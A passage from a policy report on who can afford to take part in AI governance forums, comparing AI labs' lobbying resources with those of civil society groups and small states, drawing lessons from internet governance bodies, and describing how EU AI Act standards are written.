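Knowing how one forum works only partly helps in another. Each has its own deadlines, process for taking comments and points at which a text can still be changed. One interviewee told Ki and colleagues that keeping track of these took a lot of resources during the AI Act negotiations, because much of the information wasn't public. According to CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, JTC 21 did not publish who its members and experts were in 2023, so a newcomer could not easily find out whom to approach. Most of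 the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation in the same committee, including the time required, the committee's opacity and complexity, and the dominance of industry.

Staying involved is expensive because relationships take years to build. During the AI Act negotiations, some groups could reach parliamentary assistants on WhatsApp, but only after a long physical presence in Brussels. Such a presence is hard to fund. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) explains that most civil society groups rely on fixed-term grants for specific projects, which don't pay for running costs. A group whose grant ends halfway through a three-year negotiation loses much of what it has invested.

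Technical knowledge, such as an understanding of how developers test AI models, is useful in every forum, and so is English, so the cost of acquiring them doesn't recur with each forum. That initial cost can still be too high. Full-time technical experts are so expensive that many groups rely on academics, who have limited time. English matters less on the national route into standards work, which can allow people to contribute to international standards in their own language, according to ANEC, the organization that represents European consumers in standardization.

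Some of what a group spends on standards documents for one forum also helps it take part in another. Fourteen ISO standards on AI cost about $2,500 in 2022, or nearly $180 each, according to *Regulatory Markets*. At that price, the 31 that SC 42 had published by 2024 would have cost about $5,500. But according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 can adopt standards directly from SC 42, so a group that has bought and studied one has done some of the preparation for taking part in both committees.

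P2, the premise that each forum has a roughly fixed cost of taking part, is therefore only approximately right. A second forum costs less than the first when the two forums' texts overlap. The same meeting also costs some participants more than others. A technology company with an office in Brussels can send someone across town, while a group in Kampala has to pay for a flight, a hotel and a visa application. Each additional forum is therefore a greater burden for the participants with the least money.

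### What the large labs can spend

The clearest figures for the labs come from lobbying disclosures. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports an analysis by the American political reform group Issue One that lets readers compare the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

| Company | US federal lobbying, January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $8.0 million | $7.1 million |
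| Alphabet (Google) | about $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million |

The two younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, started from much less and grew much faster. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. In the same half-year, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, according to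 Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives for the third quarter of 2025.

This money pays for lobbyists and policy staff. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, Munis reports. In March, Anthropic was tripling its policy team and preparing to open a permanent Washington office, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

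The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent €10 million of this, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, while OpenAI and Anthropic had only recently arrived (Stieffatre 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The number of full-time technology lobbyists there rose from 699 to an estimated 890 over the same two years, and 437 of them had European Parliament badges (Digital Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, but the groups took them from the EU's transparency register. For 2026, they put Meta's spending at €10 million again and Amazon's at €9 million, and called the total for all industries an underestimate (Pisonero Hernández, *Tech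 giants top lobbying spending*).

AI companies, their executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

All this shows that the labs could easily pay for a seat in every AI forum, but not that they do. Washington lobbyists mostly lobby Congress and federal agencies, and the three people OpenAI hired for its global affairs team in September 2026 will work on policy in American states, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026). But an engineer whom a lab sends to a standards committee would not normally appear in a lobbying register, so the disclosures may miss the spending that matters most for standards.

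The labs don't always spend their money supporting the same policies either. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill in 2026 that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability, even for some disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a competing bill that would make developers publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

### What civil society groups and small states have

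Globethics, an ethics organization based in Geneva, surveyed 85 organizations in 2025, and Gálvez Callirgos combined the answers with interviews and online focus groups. Most respondents were in Africa, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Only 12 of the 85 had taken part in setting standards and eight in international negotiations, while 42 worked on AI governance with academic partners and 22 in multistakeholder forums.

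Nearly half of the organizations had more than 50 employees. Their AI policy teams may still be small and overstretched, because the sample includes universities and research centers, and the employee counts don't show how many people work on AI policy. A majority named lack of money as the main limit on their ability to counterbalance concentrated power. Over half said they lacked technical expertise, and nearly 40 complained of poor coordination among civil society groups.

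Civil society groups that had taken part in AI governance in the previous three years rated their own influence at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is higher than one might expect, given that respondents ranked civil society as the least influential of the global actors they were asked about. This may be because only groups with enough capacity to take part answered the question about their own influence.

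CIVICUS surveyed a broader population, its own members, and received 293 answers. It also interviewed seven experts and held a focus group with eight representatives of civil society organizations. Only 17% of survey respondents, or about 50 organizations, try to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. Another third or so would like to, and nearly half do no such work. If organizations interested in AI were more likely to answer, 17% is too high an estimate for civil society as a whole.

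The third of respondents that would like to take part are the most relevant to P2 and P3, because something is stopping them. Respondents named a lack of funding and skilled staff as one of the main obstacles. A Ugandan organization wrote that its budget kept it out of important forums and workshops, and a respondent in Nigeria said the country had too few experts who could audit an AI system.

But some barriers would remain even with more funding. An organization in Afghanistan cited security concerns as well as a lack of resources. Others feared that governments would retaliate if they criticized official uses of AI. 45% of all respondents said that organizations using AI don't disclose when and how they use it, which makes it hard to prepare an informed contribution.

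Funding is also easier to get for some positions than for others. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India it is easy to find funding for work with an AI provider or on an AI safety institute. She said the funding disappears once researchers ask whether police forces or welfare offices need AI at all. If she is right, counting the civil society groups in a forum overstates the range of views there, because the most critical groups are the least likely to be able to afford the trip.

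Meanwhile, budgets have been shrinking. In surveys that Gálvez Callirgos cites, more than two-thirds of digital rights groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America have cut back their programs, and some have lost over 60% of their staff. After the United States froze or ended much of its foreign aid in early 2025, 55% of non-governmental organizations in a February survey reported losing staff, according to Statewatch's *UN report warns of existential threat to civil liberties*. That survey covered organizations of all kinds, so it is only weak evidence about AI groups in particular, but many AI groups compete for the same grants.

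Small states have similar problems, although they can enter any UN forum by right. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reports that many small island states depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organizations. A government in this position may attend a meeting on model testing with nobody at home who can test a model. Cai and Guan therefore consider capability more important than having a seat. They argue that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories, but much harder to enable them to evaluate models or regulate what their ministries buy. Participants in discussions that ITU recorded in 2025 also found that many countries lacked the skills, institutions and financing to govern AI, even when they had the political will.

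P3, the premise that large labs have far more capacity than other participants, is therefore well supported. The size of the gap is uncertain because the lobbying registers record money, while the surveys mostly record obstacles. The evidence is also weaker for time spent on forums than for capacity in general.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how P2 and P3 could concentrate influence. Suppose that taking part effectively in one forum takes 60 staff-days a year, including reading, calls and travel. Five labs each have 4,400 staff-days a year, the working time of about 20 people, and ten civil society groups each have 330, the working time of one and a half people. Every organization takes one seat in each forum it has enough staff time for.

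With four forums, every lab and civil society group can attend all of them, and the labs hold 20 of the 60 seats, or a third. With 40 forums, each lab can still attend all of them, because this takes only 2,400 of its 4,400 days. Each civil society group has time for only five (330 ÷ 60 = 5.5). The labs now hold 200 of the 250 seats, or four fifths, although staffing hasn't changed at any lab or civil society group.

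The change starts at a threshold. Up to five forums, the labs' share stays at a third. Beyond that, the groups remain stuck at 50 seats while the labs gain five with every new forum, so with *n* forums the labs' share is

5*n* / (5*n* + 50) = *n* / (*n* + 10).

This gives the labs half of the seats with ten forums and 58% with 14, the number that remain in the sample of sixteen described earlier. After 73 forums, the labs run out of time too, and their share stays at 88%.

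The 20-person policy team is a reasonable expense. Anthropic spent $3.5 million on federal lobbying in half a year, which would pay 23 people for a full year if each cost $150,000.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Labs' share of seats with 4 forums | With 40 forums |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33% | 80% |
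| Only five of the 40 forums matter, and all groups choose them | 33% | 33% in the forums that matter |
| The groups divide the forums among themselves | 33% | 80%, but every forum has at least one group |
| One lab sends ten people to each of the four forums | 58% | not applicable |
| Every organization sends as many people as it can afford | 88% | 88% |
| AI tools cut the cost of a forum from 60 to 45 days | 33% | 74% |
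| Labs have only 440 days each for forums | 33% | 41% |

Adding forums therefore gives the labs a larger share of the seats if three conditions hold. First, many forums matter, or nobody can tell which ones do. Second, sending extra delegates to the same forum adds little. Third, the labs actually spend their spare time on forums.

If only five forums matter and every group attends those five, participation in them is unchanged, and the labs gain little from being alone in the other 35. But the groups have to know in advance which forums will matter. If they choose at random, they will fill only about six of the 50 seats open to them in the important forums, and the labs' share there will go back to 80%. Finding out which forums matter also takes time. Monitoring 40 forums for a day and a half each per year would take 60 days, as much as attending one, so a group would have time to attend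 only four.

The groups could also divide the work. Their 50 seats are enough to put one group in every forum and two in ten of them. The labs' share of seats would stay the same, but someone from civil society would be present for every decision. One well-prepared person may be enough where a good argument can change a draft, but one or two groups are in a poor position against five labs if the chair looks for the majority view in the room. Consumer organizations already pool their work this way through ANEC, which has the right to send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee. But a consumer expert may not know what a trade union or a disability group would want, and poor coordination was among the complaints in the Globethics survey.

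The argument is also weaker if organizations can send several people to one forum. When one lab sends ten people to each of the four forums, the labs hold 56 of 96 seats before anyone has founded a new forum. If all organizations send as many people as their time allows, the labs can fill 365 seats and the groups 50, so the labs' influence is just as concentrated with four forums as with 40. The original example shows a large effect only because it allows each organization one seat per forum, which leaves most of the labs' capacity unused when there are few forums. That limit is realistic for a summit with a short guest list, but less so for a committee like SC 42, where a company with ten experts can cover ten drafts at once.

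AI tools could help small groups more than large ones, at least at first. A model can read a long draft, compare it with the previous version and list the changes. If this saved 15 of the 60 days a year that each forum takes, each group could attend seven forums instead of five, while the labs, which already attend all 40, would gain no seats. But the labs' share would fall only to 74%. To bring it back to a third, each forum would have to take only about eight days a year. Two three-day meetings with a day's travel each way already take ten days, not counting time to read the drafts. The labs could also use the time they save to write more comments, which everyone else would then have to read. CIVICUS lists over-reliance on corporate models, particularly American ones, among the risks for civil society. Groups that use these models may be preparing their criticism of a lab with that lab's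 own product.

The result depends most on how much of their staff time the labs spend on forums. Suppose nine tenths of their staff time goes to national laws, state legislatures and government contracts. Each lab then has 440 days left, enough for seven forums, and the labs together hold 35 of 85 seats. Their share rises from 33% to only 41%, even though they still have more than six times the total staff time of the civil society groups.

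## Who took part in internet governance

How much the large labs gain from additional forums depends on which forums they and everyone else attend. Most AI forums are too new to show attendance patterns over time, but the bodies that govern the internet have been meeting for decades. Several of them are open to almost anyone, and some have kept public records of who came, who spoke and who wrote the rules.

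A forum is open if its rules let anyone attend, speak and propose text without an invitation, a government's nomination or a membership fee. Such rules guarantee only access. Finding out who takes part requires counting the people in the room, the messages they send or the documents they write, and the answer can depend on which of these is counted.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, is only partly open. In July 2024 it had 195 temporary groups. Anyone could join most of them, including 141 "community groups" that try out new ideas. But only the 43 working groups can issue standards, and they admit only W3C's fee-paying members, its staff and experts it invites. An outsider who proposes an idea in a community group may therefore have to let the members decide whether it becomes a standard.

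In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) compared participation in groups open to anyone with participation in restricted groups. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when all organizations have equally many representatives and close to 1 when one organization has nearly all of them. The index was 0.44 in the open groups and 0.68 in the restricted ones, where 20 of 397 organizations supplied half of the representatives. They suggest that the membership fee selects for large organizations and those keenest to influence standards. But the restricted groups also write the standards, so companies might send more people there even if membership were free.

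### How the main internet bodies work

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Businesses, technical experts, academics and users develop its policies in their own groups, while governments only advise its board. Anyone may register for its public meetings. *Louder Voices* (MacLean, Souter and colleagues, 2002), a study for the British government and the G8, described ICANN as the first attempt to give a private organization a job that states would traditionally have given to an intergovernmental one.

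The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the technical rules that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership. Most of the work happens on public mailing lists that anyone may join, and anyone may submit a draft. A working group must then adopt the draft and revise it until there is "rough consensus", or general agreement without a vote. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) reports that working groups adopt around 20% of drafts, and that about three quarters of those become RFCs, the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards. *HTTP Cookies* explains that, by custom, participants speak for themselves and not for their employers.

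Anyone can register for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting first held in Athens in 2006. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss internet policy but don't make rules there.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets telecommunications standards. It is the least open of the four, because its member states make the final decisions on nearly everything. In 2002 it also had about 650 non-governmental members, mostly companies. MacLean and colleagues reported that these members did almost all of the standards work and civil society organizations took no part. By 2021 the ITU's membership categories were governments, companies, universities, and international and regional organizations, according to Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin's *Who Do You Think You are?* (2022).

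### Who writes the internet's technical rules

The IETF comes closest to the definition of an open forum, and researchers have studied it most thoroughly. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) traces who wrote its RFCs over two decades.

| | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in North America | 75% | 44% |
| Authors in Europe | 17% | 40% |
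| Authors in Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Authors at the ten leading employers | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Authors at universities and similar institutions | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Median time from first draft to publication | 469 days | 1,170 days |

Authorship therefore spread across countries while it became more concentrated in companies, but Africa and South America each had only about 0.5% of authors in 2020. These figures are incomplete, because the country is known for only about 70% of authors and the employer for about 80%. In April 2024, the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* linked 26% of recent authors to China, about as many as to the whole EU, but listed no known country for 42%.

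The rise in company concentration may be smaller than it looks. Google, one of the ten leading employers, first appeared in the data in 2006. If the same ten companies were counted in both years, the 2001 figure leaves out whichever firms were bigger then. Totals over a long period can hide such changes. Hardaker and Bartlett (2021) found in *Identifying temporal trends in IETF participation* that following organizations year by year revealed more than pooling all the documents.

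Individual companies' shares of authors changed considerably. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was the largest employer of authors throughout and had about 12% of them in 2020. The share employed by Huawei, its Chinese competitor, began to rise in 2005 and peaked at 9.7% in 2018. Microsoft's share fell from a peak of 3.3% to 0.7% in 2020. Microsoft could easily have paid for more engineers to attend, and in 2024 it had more representatives at W3C than any other company except Google. How much a company this rich takes part in a forum seems to depend more on what it wants from the forum than on what it can afford.

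#### Who speaks, and whose drafts succeed

Khare and colleagues examined discussion as well as authorship, using 2.1 million emails that almost 45,000 people sent to IETF lists between 2000 and 2019. They mapped who replied to whom and ranked participants by how often they connected people who had no direct contact with each other. The top 10% on this measure sent about 44% of the emails. This group also wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts each year in the 2010s.

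This dependence on a core group weakened over time. In 2000–2004, removing the best-connected 5% of participants would have shrunk the largest connected group by more than half. In 2015–2019, the same reduction would have required removing about 15%. But newcomers took increasingly long to reach the top tenth, and those who did typically stayed there for at least six or seven years.

A few people often post far more than the rest on open mailing lists. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analysed four years of discussion about web standards, from 2002 to 2006, and counted 20,697 emails from about 3,000 people. Only about 500 of them posted more than five messages, and four posted more than 500 each.

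The core is also concentrated in a few employers. Among the 915 best-connected draft authors of 2015–2019, 342 worked for just ten organizations, about 253 of them for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. It is harder to show that this concentration changes outcomes. Khare and colleagues tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts a working group would adopt, scoring each model on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. A model using only the authors' employers scored 0.61, one using only how well connected they were scored 0.66, and one using all the information, including the text of the emails, scored 0.74.

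An author's employer therefore matters somewhat, but not simply because of its size. Having an author from Cisco, AT&T, Juniper or Alcatel-Lucent was associated with better odds of adoption, and having one from China Mobile with worse odds. Huawei had many authors but no statistically significant effect. Even Cisco's advantage may come from hiring engineers who already write good drafts, so the result doesn't show that the company's name or number of authors helped its drafts get adopted.

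It is also unclear whether dividing the work among more groups affected who took part. In the early 1990s, fewer than 20 IETF working groups published RFCs each year. The number peaked at 97 in 2011, a count that includes some other publishing activities, and has usually been at least 60 since then. Over roughly the same period, the email discussion became less centralized, while authorship became more concentrated in a few companies. Neither study tests whether the number of groups caused either change.

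#### How organizations divide their attention at W3C

Across W3C's 195 groups, Google had 693 representatives, three times as many as Microsoft and 7.8% of all participants. Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69% of the members' representatives, and organizations based in the United States supplied 66%. W3C decides by consensus and gives each organization one vote however many seats it holds, but Xavier and colleagues point out that a company with many representatives can make its position look widely supported and has more people to defend it.

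They then sorted the 38 largest groups into five topics according to which organizations joined them. Of the 266 organizations with someone in these groups, 91% had more than half of their representatives in a single topic, so few try to follow everything. Smaller organizations were more interested in digital credentials and connected devices, while the largest favored a topic that combines core web technology, advertising and privacy.

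Xavier and colleagues see this as good news for small participants, who can have an impact in groups that the big companies neglect. It is less good for a consumer organization that wants to limit online tracking. Such an organization can't switch to a quieter topic, because Google, Meta and the advertising firms are active in the groups that write the rules on tracking.

### Who attends ICANN and the IGF

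ICANN has worked on inclusion for years, with programs for women, newcomers and underserved regions. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, interviewed 467 of its regular participants, meaning people who had attended at least three of nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. The interviewees were 30 board members, 132 staff and 305 members of the wider community, and the response rate was 49%.

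About a quarter of the sample, 120 people, were white men over 40 from the Global North with advanced English. Only five were women of color aged 40 or under from the Global South with less than advanced English. Jongen and Scholte also asked who had more influence in ICANN, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3 (the greatest inequality). The average was 2.2 for both language and the gap between North and South, compared with 1.4 for ethnicity, 1.3 for age and 1.1 for gender.

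The survey measured perceived influence at one point in time, and only among people who kept coming. Several of them told the interviewers that people without English skills "don't show up", which suggests that a survey including those who stayed away might have found even greater inequality. None of the five inequalities that Jongen and Scholte measured concerned employers, so their results can't settle whether companies have more influence than civil society at ICANN.

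Nearly 19,000 people from more than 7,000 organizations attended the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in person between 2006 and 2019. Civil society was the largest group throughout, with about a third of attendances, compared with 24% for governments and 12% for companies. Tjahja and colleagues count universities and their students as civil society, so the share of non-profit groups alone is smaller. They also couldn't identify the organizations behind almost 8% of attendances.

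Tjahja and colleagues tested the common complaint that the same people attend the Internet Governance Forum every year. About 60% of participants at each meeting were there for the first time, and the average person came only 1.4 times in 14 years. The forum is clearly open to newcomers. But someone who comes once has little chance to learn how it works or build alliances, so a small group of regulars could still have most of the influence. The attendance lists don't show who spoke or set the agenda.

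The IGF makes no binding decisions, which probably helps explain why companies are such a small part of it. A firm has less reason to send engineers and lawyers to a discussion than to a committee whose standard its products will have to follow. If so, counting all forums equally would overstate civil society's strength in the forums that make decisions.

### What happened when forums multiplied

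MacLean and colleagues studied an earlier increase in the number of forums. In the 1990s, companies set up many private bodies to write standards for the internet and other new technologies because they found the existing organizations too slow. The study covered three institutions (the ITU, ICANN and the WTO) and the experience of six countries: Brazil, India, Nepal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia.

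Developing countries took part most in UN development agencies and fairly often in the ITU and the WTO. Their participation was "low to non-existent" in the growing number of private and informal forums, which increasingly set the agenda. This is the closest historical match to the argument that more forums favor the strong. But the finding about participation is a judgement from interviews and case studies, without counts of participants before and after the new forums appeared. The number of forums was also not the only thing that changed, since governments were members of the ITU by right and many of the private bodies had no comparable place for them.

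People interviewed for the study mentioned poor coordination between ministries, a lack of technical expertise and little awareness that international decisions mattered at home more often than money, which they didn't generally consider the main obstacle. Some travel grants had sent "the wrong people" to meetings "for the wrong reasons". Paying for travel won't help a Tanzanian ministry much if it doesn't know who handles telecommunications at the WTO. Ministries need years to build this kind of capacity, and an extra forum can strain it even if attendance is free.

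MacLean and colleagues also pointed out that by the time an issue reached an international forum, the market, the large suppliers and the regulators of leading countries had already narrowed the options. In some parts of the industry, such as operating systems for personal computers, one company's product became the standard without any negotiation. A company could therefore have more influence than the delegates without sending anyone, which counts against relying on attendance at all.

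National and regional versions of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) began in 2007 and 2008, and there were close to a hundred by 2017, according to GISWatch's *Overview* (2017). The IGF now recognizes more than 180. On average, over 150 people attend a national meeting and over 300 attend a regional one.

These forums need not burden small groups as the worked example predicts. An organization in Uganda can travel cheaply to the meeting in its own country and has no reason to attend the other 180. More forums are a burden mainly when each deals with part of the same question, because anyone who wants to influence the answer then has to follow them all. National forums vary in whether they really include more people. Epstein and Nonnecke (2016) set out to map these forums in *Multistakeholderism in Praxis* because they differ so much in organization, funding and participation. GISWatch's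 *NRIs* (2017) adds that supporters of the IGF have a strong incentive to applaud the growing number of forums.

### When outsiders got their way

Open internet forums have sometimes adopted rules that powerful companies didn't want. In 1997 the IETF published a standard for cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor. Participants worried about privacy had won the inclusion of a rule that browsers should by default refuse cookies from third parties such as advertising networks. The advertising companies objected, but the version published in 2000 kept the protection.

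The rule had little effect at the time, though, because following an RFC is voluntary. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the two leading browsers, left third-party cookies switched on. Privacy advocates had a say in the document and got it changed, but the two companies decided how their browsers handled cookies and could ignore it.

Civil society groups had a more lasting success at ICANN. They had long wanted it to consider how its policies affect privacy and free expression. Their opportunity came when the US government prepared to give up its supervision of the internet's central naming functions, which it did in October 2016. The transfer needed broad support among ICANN's participants, including non-commercial users, and the new bylaws included a commitment to respect human rights. *The crucial and contested global public good* discusses ICANN's handling of human rights.

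Like the developing countries at Doha, the outsiders benefited because others needed their agreement. The commitment is also limited, because it doesn't oblige ICANN to enforce human rights against anyone else. It also didn't reflect a strong priority among regular participants. When Jongen and Scholte asked their 467 participants to rate eight aims and principles from 0 to 4, promoting human rights came last with 2.5, while keeping the internet technically stable came first with 3.9.

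Huawei's rise at the IETF is a third kind of success. Because the process was open, engineers from a Chinese company could join without anyone's approval, even though North Americans had dominated the body. But Huawei also had the money to keep many engineers involved for years. Its example shows that openness lets new rivals challenge established companies, which gives some protection against control by a fixed group. Openness does little, however, for participants without that kind of money.

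### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends internet governance as a model for AI standards. It says a variety of people were able to shape the internet because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) combined rough consensus with "running code", meaning working software. It also argues that broad participation sustains a standard's legitimacy and adoption.

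The ICANN interviews only partly support the link with legitimacy. Participants who saw a larger gap between North and South had less confidence in ICANN, but perceived inequality of language, age, gender or ethnicity made no significant difference. Fewer than 5% mentioned any of these inequalities when explaining their level of confidence. *Legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* reports similar average confidence across sectors and regions. The evidence about inequality comes only from insiders, and people who never managed to take part may see ICANN differently. The findings suggest that people already in an AI forum may put little pressure on it to become more inclusive, even when they consider it unequal.

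Several features of internet governance carry over to AI safety governance. Attendance is mostly voluntary and employers pay for it, so people with a commercial interest are more likely to come. English is the working language of most international technical discussions. People who stay involved for years also have an advantage, because an IETF standard now typically takes more than three years from first draft to publication, and JTC 21 took about five years to approve its first standard.

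Internet companies need common standards so that their products work together, a need AI companies don't share. A Cisco router is of little use if it can't exchange data with a Huawei router, so competitors have good reason to meet and compromise. The number of IETF drafts with authors from more than one organization rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019. An AI lab can sell a chatbot without agreeing with its rivals on how to test it for dangerous behavior, so it may stay away from a safety forum, or attend mainly to keep the requirements light, unless a law such as the AI Act gives the forum's standards some legal force.

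Knowledge is also more concentrated in AI than in internet standards work. A student with an ordinary computer can program a proposed internet protocol and show on a mailing list that it fails. Someone outside an AI lab can't test an unreleased model unless the lab grants access. The ten leading employers supplied about a third of authors at the IETF, but in a group deciding how to test the most capable AI models, the people with direct experience may come from a handful of companies. The cookie dispute is a warning because the labs control how their models behave, much as Netscape and Microsoft controlled the browsers.

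Governments have a larger role in AI governance than in internet governance. They are only advisers at ICANN and have no special status at the IETF, but they run the AI safety institutes and choose the guests at summits. They can also turn a voluntary practice into law. This gives them more power to overrule the labs than they had to overrule the browser makers. Their larger role doesn't necessarily help civil society groups, which can join an IETF mailing list without permission but need an invitation to a summit.

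Security also limits how open AI forums can be. Experts who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can't discuss their methods on a public mailing list. The IETF publishes its emails, drafts and minutes, and most of what researchers know about participation there comes from these archives. Comparable records are rare in AI, so studies of its standards committees have much less evidence to work with.

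## Who writes AI standards

A standards committee has a balance of interests when every group that a standard will affect takes part in writing it and no group can settle the text alone. A company that will have to follow the standard has an interest, or stake, in the outcome, as does a job applicant whom an AI system might reject. Balance depends on whom the participants speak for, which isn't always clear from their nationality or job title.

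*Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's early 2025 investigation of JTC 21, reports that consultants there don't have to declare publicly whose interest they represent. Insiders suggested that large companies pay some of them to join national standards bodies in countries where the companies have no office. When a consultant doesn't name her client, the other members of a committee can't tell whether she works for an AI company, and so belongs with industry, or for a labor ministry. A committee with many such consultants could be badly unbalanced without anyone knowing.

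Delegates from several countries may also share one employer. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised their hands at the same time, made very similar points, and turned out to have the same line manager. Under the definition, these seven people represent one interest. This is less clear when delegates cast national votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the committee at home agreed on, whoever employs her. In that case, seven delegates from one company upset the balance only if the company also helped to shape the seven national positions.

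### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The AI Act leaves a lot for standards to settle. For example, it requires any risk that a high-risk system still poses to health, safety or fundamental rights to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. High-risk systems include many used by schools, employers and operators of critical infrastructure. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) accept in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that standards are important for encouraging good practice. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they also observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire.

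A harmonised standard normally goes through seven steps. The European Commission described most of them in February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

| Step | Who can speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for a standard | The Commission; four accredited stakeholder groups, which it consults beforehand | The Commission issues the request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it |
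| 2. Drafting in a working group | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint; stakeholder groups; Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus, which the group's convenor judges |
| 3. National positions | Members of each country's "mirror committee" | The mirror committee, by consensus |
| 4. Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body; partner and liaison organizations | JTC 21, which considers the comments |
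| 5. Formal vote | National delegations | National standards bodies only |
| 6. Review | Commission officials | The Commission |
| 7. Citation in the Official Journal | The European Parliament and member states, which can object afterwards | The Commission |

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. It covers quality management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to make sure that its AI products meet the Act's requirements. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards on ten aspects of AI, and it amended the request in 2025. The draft of EN 18286 opened for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).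 It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took nearly three and a half years from the first request.

#### Where numbers help

Large numbers help most in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can offer it as a first draft, and has good reason to, because a standard close to its own policy will be cheap to follow. Nobody votes at this stage, so a convenor who hears the same view from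 several people may conclude that the group agrees.

Only national standards bodies take part in the formal vote, so a company has to win over mirror committees one country at a time. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch, if it pays the membership fee. Shrishak said that if he were Google, he would send his best people to Germany and France and repeat the message everywhere else.

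A few national bodies publish who sits on their AI committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of three. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, while academics and researchers made up 18% and civil society 4%. The British committee, which takes part in European standards work despite Brexit, also had an industry majority, and only two of its 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organizations. Committees that don't publish their membership may be more or less balanced than these three.

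Because of its national committees, JTC 21 takes more resources to influence than a single forum would. A company with offices in ten countries can follow a draft in ten mirror committees and in the European working group. A German consumer charity will probably manage one or two of these, though it can at least make its case at home and in German. Multiplying forums are argued to have the same effect, but here it occurs within one standards process that has worked through national bodies since long before AI forums began to multiply.

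The public enquiry is open to more people than any other stage. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, as can 17 organizations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European network of equality bodies, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. But the enquiry begins only when the working group has finished its draft, so commenters are asking to change a text that others have already compromised on. Copies of a draft can also be expensive. The German standards body, DIN (2026), offered the draft of EN 18286 for €149.80 and up.

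#### What the Commission can do

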